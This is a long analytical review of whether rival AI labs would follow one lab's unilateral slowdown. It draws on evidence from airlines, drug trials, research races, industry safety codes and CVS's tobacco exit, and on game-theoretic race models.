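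Ciliberto and Williams also estimated how closely pairs of airlines cooperated. Pairs that shared few markets, such as Delta and Alaska with 35 in the second quarter of 2007, did not cooperate on fares. Pairs that shared many, such as Delta and US Airways with 1,150, cooperated almost perfectly, and sharing more markets made little further difference.

The pattern could also arise without any fear of retaliation. *The Competitive Effect of Multimarket Contact* (Arie, Markovich and Varela, 2012) models firms that first buy capacity and then divide it among markets. A firm with many markets that its rival does not serve can easily move capacity out of a shared market when the rival expands there, which encourages the rival to expand. As more of their business overlaps, both firms lose this flexibility, and competition can soften even though neither is holding back. The paper found some support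 for this mechanism in airline data, but the data could not show which explanation accounts for the higher fares.

### When forbearance fails

Some firms do not follow the golden rule. In *Has The "Golden Rule" Lost Its Aura?*, Chellappa, Sin and Sambamurthy studied the 500 largest domestic routes in 2004 and included two low-fare airlines, Southwest and JetBlue, that were not in Evans and Kessides's data. Contact with the other major airlines was associated with fares that were 8.9% higher, while contact with Southwest and JetBlue was associated with fares that were 1.7% lower.

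Chellappa and colleagues attribute this to the two airlines' commitment to consistently low prices. One of them charged no more on the 59 routes where it had almost no competition than it did elsewhere. Costs may also matter, because an airline with low costs has less reason to fear a price war. Kim, Kim and Tan estimated that carrying an extra passenger cost Southwest about $137 and seven other airlines between $209 and $250. A threat of retaliation therefore works poorly against a rival whose business is built on the behaviour others want to deter.

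In *Hypercompetition in a Multimarket Environment*, Gimeno and Woo (1996) used data on more than 3,000 city pairs and found that meeting in many markets strongly reduced rivalry between airlines, while having similar strategies moderately increased it. Earlier researchers had found that similarity reduces rivalry, possibly because similar airlines also tend to meet in many markets.

Gimeno's *Multipoint competition, market rivalry and firm performance* tested more detailed conditions using 3,171 city pairs from 1984 to 1988. Contact in other markets restrained airlines more when those markets were closely related to the one in question and both airlines had important positions in them. It also had more effect when those markets were concentrated, growing quickly and free of competitors that served only one market. Growth probably helps because it increases the future profit that retaliation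 could destroy.

### Do AI developers have reason to hold back?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell chat assistants, coding tools and access to their models for use in other companies' software. Google also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and owns a stake in it. The three companies share far fewer markets than Delta and US Airways, which shared 1,150, but coding is a large part of Anthropic's business, while a single air route is a tiny part of an airline's.

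The markets also differ, as Bernheim and Whinston's theory requires. Anthropic relies heavily on programmers and business customers, OpenAI on the consumers who use ChatGPT, and Google on advertising, so each has a market where it would rather not compete hard. The markets meet several of Gimeno's conditions too, because they are closely related, concentrated and growing fast.

But a company that gives away open-weight models may have few markets in which OpenAI or Anthropic could retaliate, so it could act as Southwest did. AI is also a young technology, and *Boundary conditions of the mutual forbearance hypothesis*, a study of disk-drive makers between 1991 and 1995, argues that forbearance grows as a technology matures. All its data come from before the industry settled on a dominant design, so they provide little direct evidence about the mature stage.

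A company's structure may also affect whether its managers can reduce rivalry. Korn and Rock (2001) suggest this in *Beyond multimarket contact to mutual forbearance*, as a proposition to test. Google's cloud business, for example, profits when Anthropic grows, while its model developers compete with Anthropic for customers. For Google to hold back, someone would have to weigh both interests.

Google has a more direct reason to compete less aggressively with Anthropic, because it owns part of the company. But it would also share in the profit if Anthropic won customers from OpenAI. The investment could soften rivalry between Google and Anthropic without slowing the field.

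Labs divide their chips among chat, coding and research, much as the firms in Arie and colleagues' model divide capacity among markets. A lab that delays one model can use the chips for another product, so its rivals may face less competition in one market and more in another.

The most serious objection is that forbearance on price does not imply forbearance in research. Labs could stop undercutting each other and still race to build more capable models. They might even race faster, because higher prices would leave them more money for chips.

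Research is also harder to deter with threats of retaliation. Airlines can see each other's fares almost at once and reverse a price cut the next day. A lab may not learn of a rival's training run until it is over, and by then the rival has knowledge that retaliation cannot take away. If the new model is good enough, the rival may be too far ahead to punish. Compared with the route example, the rival's gain from attacking would be much larger than 10 and its loss from retaliation much smaller than 15.

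Theeke and Lee, in *Multimarket Contact and Rivalry over Knowledge-based Resources*, argue that contact across markets increases rivalry over knowledge, and they report supporting evidence. Firms that meet in many markets have more to fear from imitation, and the threat of retaliation is not enough to stop them from fighting to protect what they know. If the same holds for AI labs, more overlap between their markets would make them more secretive, and one lab's restraint would be harder for others to verify.

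Studies of research spending do not show that firms generally slow down together. Machokoto and colleagues found that a firm's spending on research and development follows that of its peers, but a cut would not necessarily spread. According to Grebel and Nesta, who tested a model on the world's largest manufacturers, whether firms respond to a rival's research by doing more or less depends on how directly their products compete and how much knowledge leaks between them. Frontier labs compete directly, and ideas leak between them through papers and departing staff, so it is uncertain even whether they would respond to a rival's cut by doing more research or less.

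Labs could still deliberately apply the logic of linked markets. A joint pause that would otherwise fail might hold if any lab that broke it also lost its chip supply, just as route 1 protects route 2. A cloud supplier is well placed to notice a large training run, but it earns money from every chip it rents out, so it would itself lose revenue by cutting a lab off.

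## Evidence from other industries on stopped projects and voluntary safety codes

Drug companies often abandon products after years of work, and they usually announce it. Researchers can therefore study many cases in which one firm stopped and its competitors had to decide whether to go on, which studies of price cuts and launches don't offer. Most of these projects ended because the drug failed, so stopping was not a sacrifice. But competitors still had to work out whether the news was a warning about their own drug or a chance to win the market.

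### When a competitor stops a drug trial

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 drug projects from 1997 to 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease and had reached phase II trials, the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger measured how much more often companies dropped a project in the two quarters after a competitor announced a failure. Like Gao, he used a Cox model, comparing projects of the same age for the same disease.

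On average, a competitor's failure barely changed the rate at which companies dropped their own projects. Krieger then separated the failures by whether the two drugs shared a market (treated the same disease) and whether they shared a technology (acted on the same biological target in the same way). When they shared both, the rate rose by 109%. It rose by 17% when they shared only the technology, and did not change on average when they shared only the market.

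For example, suppose a company must spend another $20 million on a drug with a 30% chance of earning $100 million. A competitor's failure can lower that chance, increase the potential earnings, or do both.

| Competitor's failed drug | Chance of success | Prize ($m) | Expected profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100 | 10 |
| Same disease, different technology | 30% | 120 | 16 |
| Different disease, same technology | 25% | 100 | 5 |
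| Same disease, same technology | 15% | 120 | −2 |

The company stops only in the last row. It has one fewer competitor, but it has also learned that its own drug will probably fail. The warning is stronger than when the drugs treat different diseases, because a side effect that rules out a drug for one disease may be acceptable for another.

In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and cited epacadostat's failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

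Such cases are less common than the 109% figure might suggest. Companies dropped only about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even at double that rate they would have kept about 95% going for the next six months. Some companies also treated a competitor's failure as an opportunity. Where few drugs were competing for a disease, companies became less likely to drop a project after a competitor with a different technology failed. Losing one competitor matters more when there are few, as in frontier AI.

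Companies with projects in phase III, the last stage of trials, showed no response to competitors' failures in phase II, probably because they already had better evidence of their own. Companies also reacted less to a failure in another disease when many others were still testing the same technology. They dropped their own projects 7% to 16% more often after such a failure, compared with more than 80% more often when few others were testing it. Krieger suggests that they were waiting for more results, or that the others' persistence reassured them.

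Two companies might also drop similar drugs at the same time because both drugs failed independently. Krieger found no rise in exits before the competitor's announcement, which makes this explanation less likely.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build similar models for many of the same customers, so they resemble the companies that responded most strongly. But when a trial shows that a drug harms patients, regulators usually refuse to approve it, so the result is also evidence that a competitor's version will lose money. An AI model that is dangerous because it is good at hacking might still sell very well. Evidence of that danger gives a rival lab a commercial reason to stop only if it expects governments, courts or customers to punish it for releasing its own model. Otherwise, it will stop only if it cares about the harm itself.

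### Racing by spending more and racing by checking less

Theories of winner-take-all races imply that competitors should watch each other's spending and respond to it. If AI labs are in such a race, one lab's slower pace should change how hard the others work. Cockburn and Henderson, in *Racing to Invest?* (1994), looked for this kind of response in drug research, using internal data on individual research programmes at ten major companies. They found that a company's investment was only weakly related to its rivals' investment. On that evidence, a lab that cut its research budget should not expect others to cut theirs, or to raise them much.

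But a company can also race by testing less on the same budget, which spending figures would not show. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this kind of racing in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists deposit each structure in a public data bank, which scores how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used these scores to compare the quality of hurried and unhurried work without relying on anyone's opinion.

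They ranked proteins by how many citations they estimated each would attract. Proteins near the top of the ranking were 60% more likely than those near the bottom to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists also finished their work on the top proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Adjusting for proteins' size and complexity, in case important ones are harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures fell less as proteins became more important. Using these groups as a comparison, Hill and Stein estimate that competition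 lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and saved more than four months.

In a survey experiment, 309 structural biologists each imagined working on a project. Those who imagined that another team was almost certainly working on it too expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined that they almost certainly had no competitor. Those with an imagined competitor also planned slightly fewer checks. In a larger survey covering other sciences, competition shortened the expected time in every field.

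This survey result is encouraging for unilateral restraint because it suggests that people take more care when they stop worrying about a competitor. But in the survey, the competitor was gone completely. When one AI lab delays a model, several others carry on, and the lab that paused may resume within weeks. A lab is more likely to stop worrying about competitors if its only close rival pauses than if one of five does.

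Scientists may also rush because they overestimate how much they would lose if another team published first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). According to iSchools, structural biologists in a separate survey of 877 overestimated both their chance of being beaten and how much they would lose.

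If AI developers make the same mistake, good information about rivals' progress could slow them down even if nobody agreed to a pause. This would not work if the leading lab really can gain a lasting advantage. Scientists who lose a race can still publish and move on to another protein, whereas a lab that falls behind may lose the money and staff it needs to catch up.

### Why weak performers join voluntary codes

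AI developers have also responded to pressure by adopting shared rules. The American chemical industry did this in 1989. Its reputation had been falling for years, partly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry for one company's accident, so careful companies suffered too. The industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of six codes and more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

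The codes required companies to adopt certain practices, such as working to reduce waste, but companies could choose their own targets. Companies assessed their own progress each year, no outside auditor had to check the results, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted the emissions by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members included the larger and better-known companies, but they polluted more than similar companies that had not joined.

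Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, non-members did more than members to meet the code's aims, though the timing alone cannot rule out other causes.

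A company with a poor record can gain a lot from joining a code that nobody enforces. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a clean company and 20 to a dirty one, which has more criticism to deflect. Following the code costs the clean company 2, because it already does most of what the code requires, but it costs the dirty company 30. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, do nothing and gain 20, while the clean company gains 8. If auditors catch every violation and the association expels violators, the dirty company would have to spend 30 to gain 20, so it stays out.

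Economists call the first problem adverse selection, meaning that the people or companies with the most to hide are the keenest to join. A related problem, moral hazard, arises after joining, when the protection of membership makes members less careful. A chemical company could cite its membership in court as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, which reduced the cost of an accident to the company.

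The evidence for moral hazard and adverse selection is weaker than this logic may suggest. Many of the dirtier companies may have belonged to the trade association before it had a code. Companies that joined after 1990 polluted more than their peers, but so did those that left, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

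Lenox and Nash compared four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the programmes that avoided attracting weak performers had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. The threat of expulsion may have kept weak performers away, but four programmes are too few to show that it did.

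Expelling a company makes membership a more reliable sign of good conduct, but the company can go on polluting. Expulsion changes how outsiders behave only if customers, investors or governments treat them worse than members. Trade associations can do little more on their own, because competition law restricts how companies may punish each other.

Self-regulation had stronger support in the American nuclear power industry. The industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could pass its assessments to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. The institute also had fewer companies to supervise, and they competed less because the government regulated their business. King and Lenox think these conditions help explain the institute's success in reducing the risk of accidents.

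By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King lists impartial checks and pressure from governments or campaigners among the features of effective programmes.

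Joining a code is therefore weak evidence that a company has matched its rivals' restraint. The same applies to AI developers signing the White House accord, unless outsiders can check what each lab does. Checking is harder in AI than in chemicals, where King and Lenox could compare companies' conduct with their promises only because the law made companies report their emissions every year.

The chemical industry offers one reason for a leading lab to act alone. Lenox argues that large companies such as Dow and DuPont kept supporting Responsible Care, even though other companies took advantage of it, because they had the most to lose if the industry's reputation collapsed. A leading AI lab may be in the same position if it expects a disaster caused by any lab to bring strict regulation on all of them.

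### When CVS stopped selling cigarettes

In February 2014 CVS, one of the two largest pharmacy chains in the United States, announced that it would stop selling tobacco. It removed cigarettes from its stores that September and expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, less than 2% of its revenue. The decision resembles a lab's restraint more than a failed drug trial does, because CVS gave up a legal, profitable product without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

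CVS's main rivals did not follow its decision to stop selling tobacco. In March 2014, more than two dozen state attorneys general wrote to retailers including Walgreens, Rite Aid and Walmart, urging them to stop too, but those three kept selling it. Walgreens stopped selling tobacco to people under 21 in 2019, but that was a much smaller step, taken five years later and under pressure from the federal government, so it is hard to call it a response to CVS.

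CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco gave rivals no new information, since everyone already knew that smoking kills, and it gave them a chance to pick up customers. CVS also had a motive that its rivals only partly shared. It was trying to win business from employers and health insurers as a healthcare company, and it changed its name to CVS Health on the day tobacco sales ended. A lab that sells mainly to cautious businesses might similarly gain from restraint that would only cost a rival money.

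People still bought fewer cigarettes after CVS stopped selling them. CVS's own researchers studied 13 states where the company had at least 15% of the pharmacy market. Over eight months, people there bought about 95 million fewer packs from all retailers combined than the researchers would otherwise have expected, a drop of about 1%. In a later study, the company's researchers found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely than other smoking households to stop buying them. CVS had an interest in these results, but they are plausible because some smokers who have to make a separate trip for cigarettes will buy fewer.

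Restraint can reduce harm even when every rival ignores it, as long as some customers don't switch. But AI customers can switch more easily than smokers. A programmer who cannot use one lab's model can often start using another's within minutes, and a determined attacker will make the effort to switch. CVS also risked only the sales it gave up, because other retailers could not use their extra cigarette sales to build a better cigarette. A lab that gains customers from a rival's delay can spend the revenue on its next model.

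In these industries, competitors followed mainly when stopping was in their own interest or when following cost them little.

| Case | What competitors did | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failed drug trial, same disease and technology | Some matched, but most carried on | The failure was bad news about their own drug |
| Failed drug trial, same disease but different technology | Mostly ignored it; some exploited it in small markets | They had one competitor fewer and no new reason for doubt |
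| Research races | Kept spending much the same, but took more time if they expected no competitor | Being second is costly, and scientists overestimate the cost |
| Responsible Care | Members matched on paper | Membership offered protection and nobody enforced the codes |
| CVS and tobacco | Ignored it, and probably gained some customers | Cigarettes remained legal and profitable |

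## Game-theoretic models of one lab slowing down

An AI catastrophe could ruin every lab, including those that didn't cause it, so each lab has a selfish reason to care how fast the others go. This differs from the case of CVS giving up cigarettes, where the harm from its rivals' continued sales fell on smokers. Economists have built formal models of the labs' situation that use assumptions about profit and danger to predict whether a rival will slow down. The models are not evidence of how labs behave, but they show which facts about labs would matter most.

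Economists solve most of these models by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can gain by changing only its own. To study unilateral restraint, they can fix one lab at a slower speed and work out what the others would do.

### An early model of cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity is 0 if teams don't mind who wins and 1 if they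 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ and e are both 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers each team's safety level from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The teams choose only once, so no team can respond to another's restraint.

### When a commitment makes rivals slow down

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly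 and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

This result depends on the firms believing that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt all of them. It also depends on each firm dividing its budget between speed and safety, so a firm that feels less pressure to hurry can move money into safety.

In an invented example of the trade-off, two labs, A and B, each split a budget between speed and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe is the fraction of its own budget it spent on speed. A lab's payoff is 1 if it wins without a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

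| A's spending on speed | B's best reply | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 28% | 32% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 30% |
| 10% | 23% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 19% |

The first row shows the equilibrium. When A commits to spending less on speed, B's chance of winning rises, and B uses some of that advantage to make its victory safer. A modest commitment leaves both labs better off, while a drastic one cuts the risk much further but leaves A worse off. B gains more than A in either case, so each lab would prefer the other to commit first.

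Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that firms in a crowded market race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would reach them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar logic to a winner-takes-all race. A catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser equally, so it doesn't affect how a competitor compares going first with going second.

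That reasoning is strongest when one lab's restraint would hardly change the total danger. If three labs create most of the danger, each can reduce it noticeably by slowing down, and a selfish lab should take that into account.

### A race between three labs

Gan works out how much danger a lab would accept to avoid falling behind. In the main version of the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing capacity to devote to making AI more capable, and keep to that share. Safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It takes 18 months if every lab puts half its capacity into capability research.

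The labs compete for a prize, Π, which is the extra value of ending up as the commercial leader. Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. If lab n finishes after Tₙ months, its chance is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + … + e^(−κT_N))

Economists call this a logit contest. κ measures how much a month's lead matters. If κ is 0, every lab has the same chance of winning regardless of speed, and if κ is very large, the first lab to finish almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075, so a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were tied.

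Each lab also has a value, B, that it keeps even if it loses the contest, provided that no lab causes a catastrophe. Its payoff is

Uₙ = (chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + B)

The second term discounts future money at a rate r of 0.25% a month. Going faster raises a lab's second and third terms and lowers its first.

We can find the speed at which a lab stops accelerating by considering a one-month delay. If every lab took one more month, the total hazard of the race would fall by some amount V. (Small hazards are almost equal to probabilities.) Each of the N labs creates 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that delays alone reduces the total by V/N.

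The delay costs that lab r, because its money arrives later. It also costs κ(N−1)π/N, because the lab is less likely to win the prize. Here π is the prize as a share of everything the labs could earn, or Π/(Π + NB). A racing lab settles at the speed where the benefit of another month equals its cost. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

Gan sets the prize at three times B, which makes π one half. With three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing lab therefore rejects a delay that would cut the hazard by 5% for each month all the labs waited.

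A shared rule delays all the labs together, so it doesn't lower any lab's chance of winning. The group also counts all the danger it creates, whereas a lab acting alone counts only a third. The condition becomes V = r, so the group would accept a month's delay for a 0.25% cut in hazard.

| | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing capacity spent on capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
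|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These inputs are illustrative. Gan did not measure κ, but assumed that racing labs would spend 50% on research and chose the κ that made them do so. The 8.3% therefore depends on that assumption and is little evidence of how competitive real labs are. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a racing lab accepts a month's delay for a cut of 1.7%, about seven times the common rule's figure instead of 33 times. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, and below about 12% no value of κ produces 50% spending in the model.

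### Do rivals slow down or speed up?

Gan also finds that if the labs start level and one slows slightly, the others slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N−2) and speed up if it is smaller. A winner ends up with Π + B and a loser with B, so the others slow down if the winner ends up with more than (N−1)² times as much as a loser.

| Labs in the race | Rivals slow if Π/B is above | The winner must be worth more than |
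|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 times a loser |
| 3 | 3 | 4 times a loser |
| 4 | 8 | 9 times a loser |

With two labs, any prize is enough for a rival to slow down. With three, the prize has to be large, and with four, very large. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only serious contenders, the three-lab case (second row) applies. Adding Meta and xAI would raise the threshold for Π/B to 15.

The condition comes from two opposing effects. When A slows, each rival becomes more likely to win. A head start changes a lab's chances most when they are near 50%, so a rival whose chance rises from 33% to 40% gains more from each extra month of lead. But that rival also expects to earn more, so a further increase in its chances adds proportionately less to its payoff, and it has more to lose in a catastrophe.

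The figures below, calculated from Gan's formulas, show how much a rival gains by finishing a month earlier, as a percentage of its payoff. They exclude the 0.25% it gains from receiving its money sooner.

| Size of prize | Gain when its chance of winning is 33% | Gain when its chance is 40% | Response to A's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to B | 1.25% | 1.29% | Speeds up |
| 3 times B | 2.50% | 2.45% | Slows slightly |
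| 10 times B | 3.85% | 3.60% | Slows |

With only two labs, each starts at 50%, where a head start already matters most. The first effect therefore disappears, and the rival slows down.

In Gan's model, a larger prize makes every lab race faster, but it also makes rivals more willing to ease off when one lab does. This counts against the common argument that a winner-takes-most market makes unilateral restraint hopeless. In the earlier example of two labs with two speeds, however, a bigger reward for being alone in front made B speed up. The results differ because B could get that reward only if A slowed down, whereas Gan's labs can win the prize whether or not a competitor slows down. Predicting a rival's response therefore requires knowing how much of the reward for racing is available only when a competitor holds back.

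Gan's choice of three labs and a prize of three times B lies exactly on the boundary. The other labs don't respond if one lab slows very slightly, but they do if it slows a lot.

### What one lab achieves alone

Gan calculated what happens when one of the three labs cuts its research and the other two adjust.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had made the same cut | Share of the common rule's benefit |
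|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

A lab that almost halts its research moves its two rivals from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same level would achieve.

Most of that benefit comes directly from the one lab's slowing. In Gan's model each racing lab creates a third of the hazard, so if one nearly stopped and the others ignored it, the risk would still fall to about 61%. The rivals' slowing accounts for only four of the 18 percentage points. They slow so little because they are still racing each other. With one lab almost out of the contest, each has nearly a 50% chance of winning the prize and still gains a lot from a head start.

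The three labs would not keep a promise to follow the common rule without enforcement. At the agreed pace, another month's delay cuts the hazard by only 0.25%, and a lab acting in its own interest would need a cut of 8.3% to accept the delay, so each would gain by speeding up again. For a similar reason, Gan expects that the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

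The model leaves sales to customers out of a lab's payoff, so a rival can't exploit a lab's restraint in the most obvious way, by winning its customers and spending the revenue on its next AI system. Labs also can't change their research share during the race. Including lost customers could make the rivals' response less favourable and would certainly make restraint more expensive for the restrained lab.

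Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models a leading group of labs and a foreign follower that keeps racing whatever the leader does. If the leader slows just enough to keep its own hazard below a ceiling, and moves the freed computing capacity into safety, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. Without a follower, the same policy would lower the chance from 75% to 65%. A milder form of restraint, in which researchers may use only models that are some months old, raises the global chance from 80% to 87%.

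A shared rule among the leading labs has the same weakness if it doesn't cover the follower. If the leading labs adopt the research share that would be best without a foreign rival, the follower overtakes them after about 14 months. Even at the slowest shared pace that keeps them ahead, the global chance of catastrophe is 72%. These figures depend on illustrative inputs, as Gan's main results do, but they show that one committed racer can reverse the effect of restraint.

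### When labs can watch and respond

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a pace once and keeps to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries competing to build superintelligence, also lets the players choose only once and lists this among its simplifications. Real labs can pause for a month, see what their rivals do and start again.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two labs that each choose, at every moment, a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the labs do. There is no danger while the more capable lab's AI stays at or below the level that safety can handle. Above that level, a disaster that would permanently end both labs' profits could happen at any moment, and the risk never falls as the gap between capability and safety grows. Pacing means advancing at speed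 g.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both labs earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard, and then ask whether racing, pacing or both can be an equilibrium. The middle column below uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

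| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1−g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

When both labs race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1−g. Each unit of that growth raises profits by only α−β, because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. If the extra profit growth exceeds the hazard, pacing can't last, since either lab would do better by racing. The upper limit applies to a lab whose rival races whatever happens. By slowing, that lab would lose α for each unit of progress it gave up, and its rival wouldn't slow in return, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is greater than (1−g)α.

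The middle region exists because labs hurt each other by advancing, and it widens as β increases. A rival's response matters most in this region. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced labs each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, measured in units of the lab's current rate of profit. Both prefer pacing together, but if each expects the other to race, both race. The laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game with three similar regions.

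Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with a lab that has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing throughout. If the rival starts pacing after catching up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader risks about 0.005 for a possible gain of 0.025, so slowing is worthwhile if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will pace. The 17% depends on the invented inputs, but a lab doesn't always need to be confident that its rival will pace before it tries slowing down.

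In the pacing equilibrium, a lab that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. Only the most capable AI creates danger in this model, so the follower earns more by catching up without adding risk. If the follower slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and might decide not to wait at all. The leader determines the level of danger, so it has a reason to slow down if it expects the follower to pace afterwards.

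The leader doesn't always pause. If its AI is already far beyond what safety methods can handle, the leader does better to keep racing, because that AI would stay in use and dangerous during a pause, and safety might take too long to catch up. If safety is closer behind, the leader may race for a while and pause later.

In this model, a rival that speeds up after a leader's restraint can be catching up before both labs pace, although it would normally seem to be exploiting the restraint. OpenAI's rapid progress towards Mythos Preview's hacking ability in spring 2026 would therefore fit either equilibrium. An observer would have to see what a follower does after catching up to tell the two apart.

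The threat of a future race can also keep labs at a slower pace. Each lab paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either one races. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works if each lab does at least as well when both pace as when both race, unless the hazard is so high that a lab would be unwilling to carry out the threat. Airlines that feared retaliation on other routes held back from cutting fares for much the same reason, but a training run is much harder for a rival to see than a fare cut.

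### What hidden capabilities change

Fudenberg and Koh model this problem as a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, the capability earns nothing and creates no risk, and the rival cannot see it. A lab that secretly starts racing can therefore build a lead before the rival responds. The rival can race too once it finds out, but it never catches up because both labs are then moving at full speed.

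The table shows what a lab gains by cheating this way, calculated from their formula with the earlier example's inputs and a constant hazard of 0.9. Pacing is worth 0.400 in every case.

| Delay before the rival finds out | Payoff from secretly racing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

A lab doesn't benefit from cheating if its rival finds out quickly, but it does once the delay exceeds about 0.61. The time units are arbitrary, so this can't be converted into months. Secrecy matters mainly when the effective hazard is between the lower and upper limits. Below that range, pacing fails even when the delay is very short, and above it, pacing can survive any delay because neither lab wants to race even if the other does.

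Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. An outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could work inside a lab and report on it. A lab considering restraint would do better to let outsiders verify its pause and to ask for the same access to its rivals, because a rival that can cheat unseen has less reason to match the pause.

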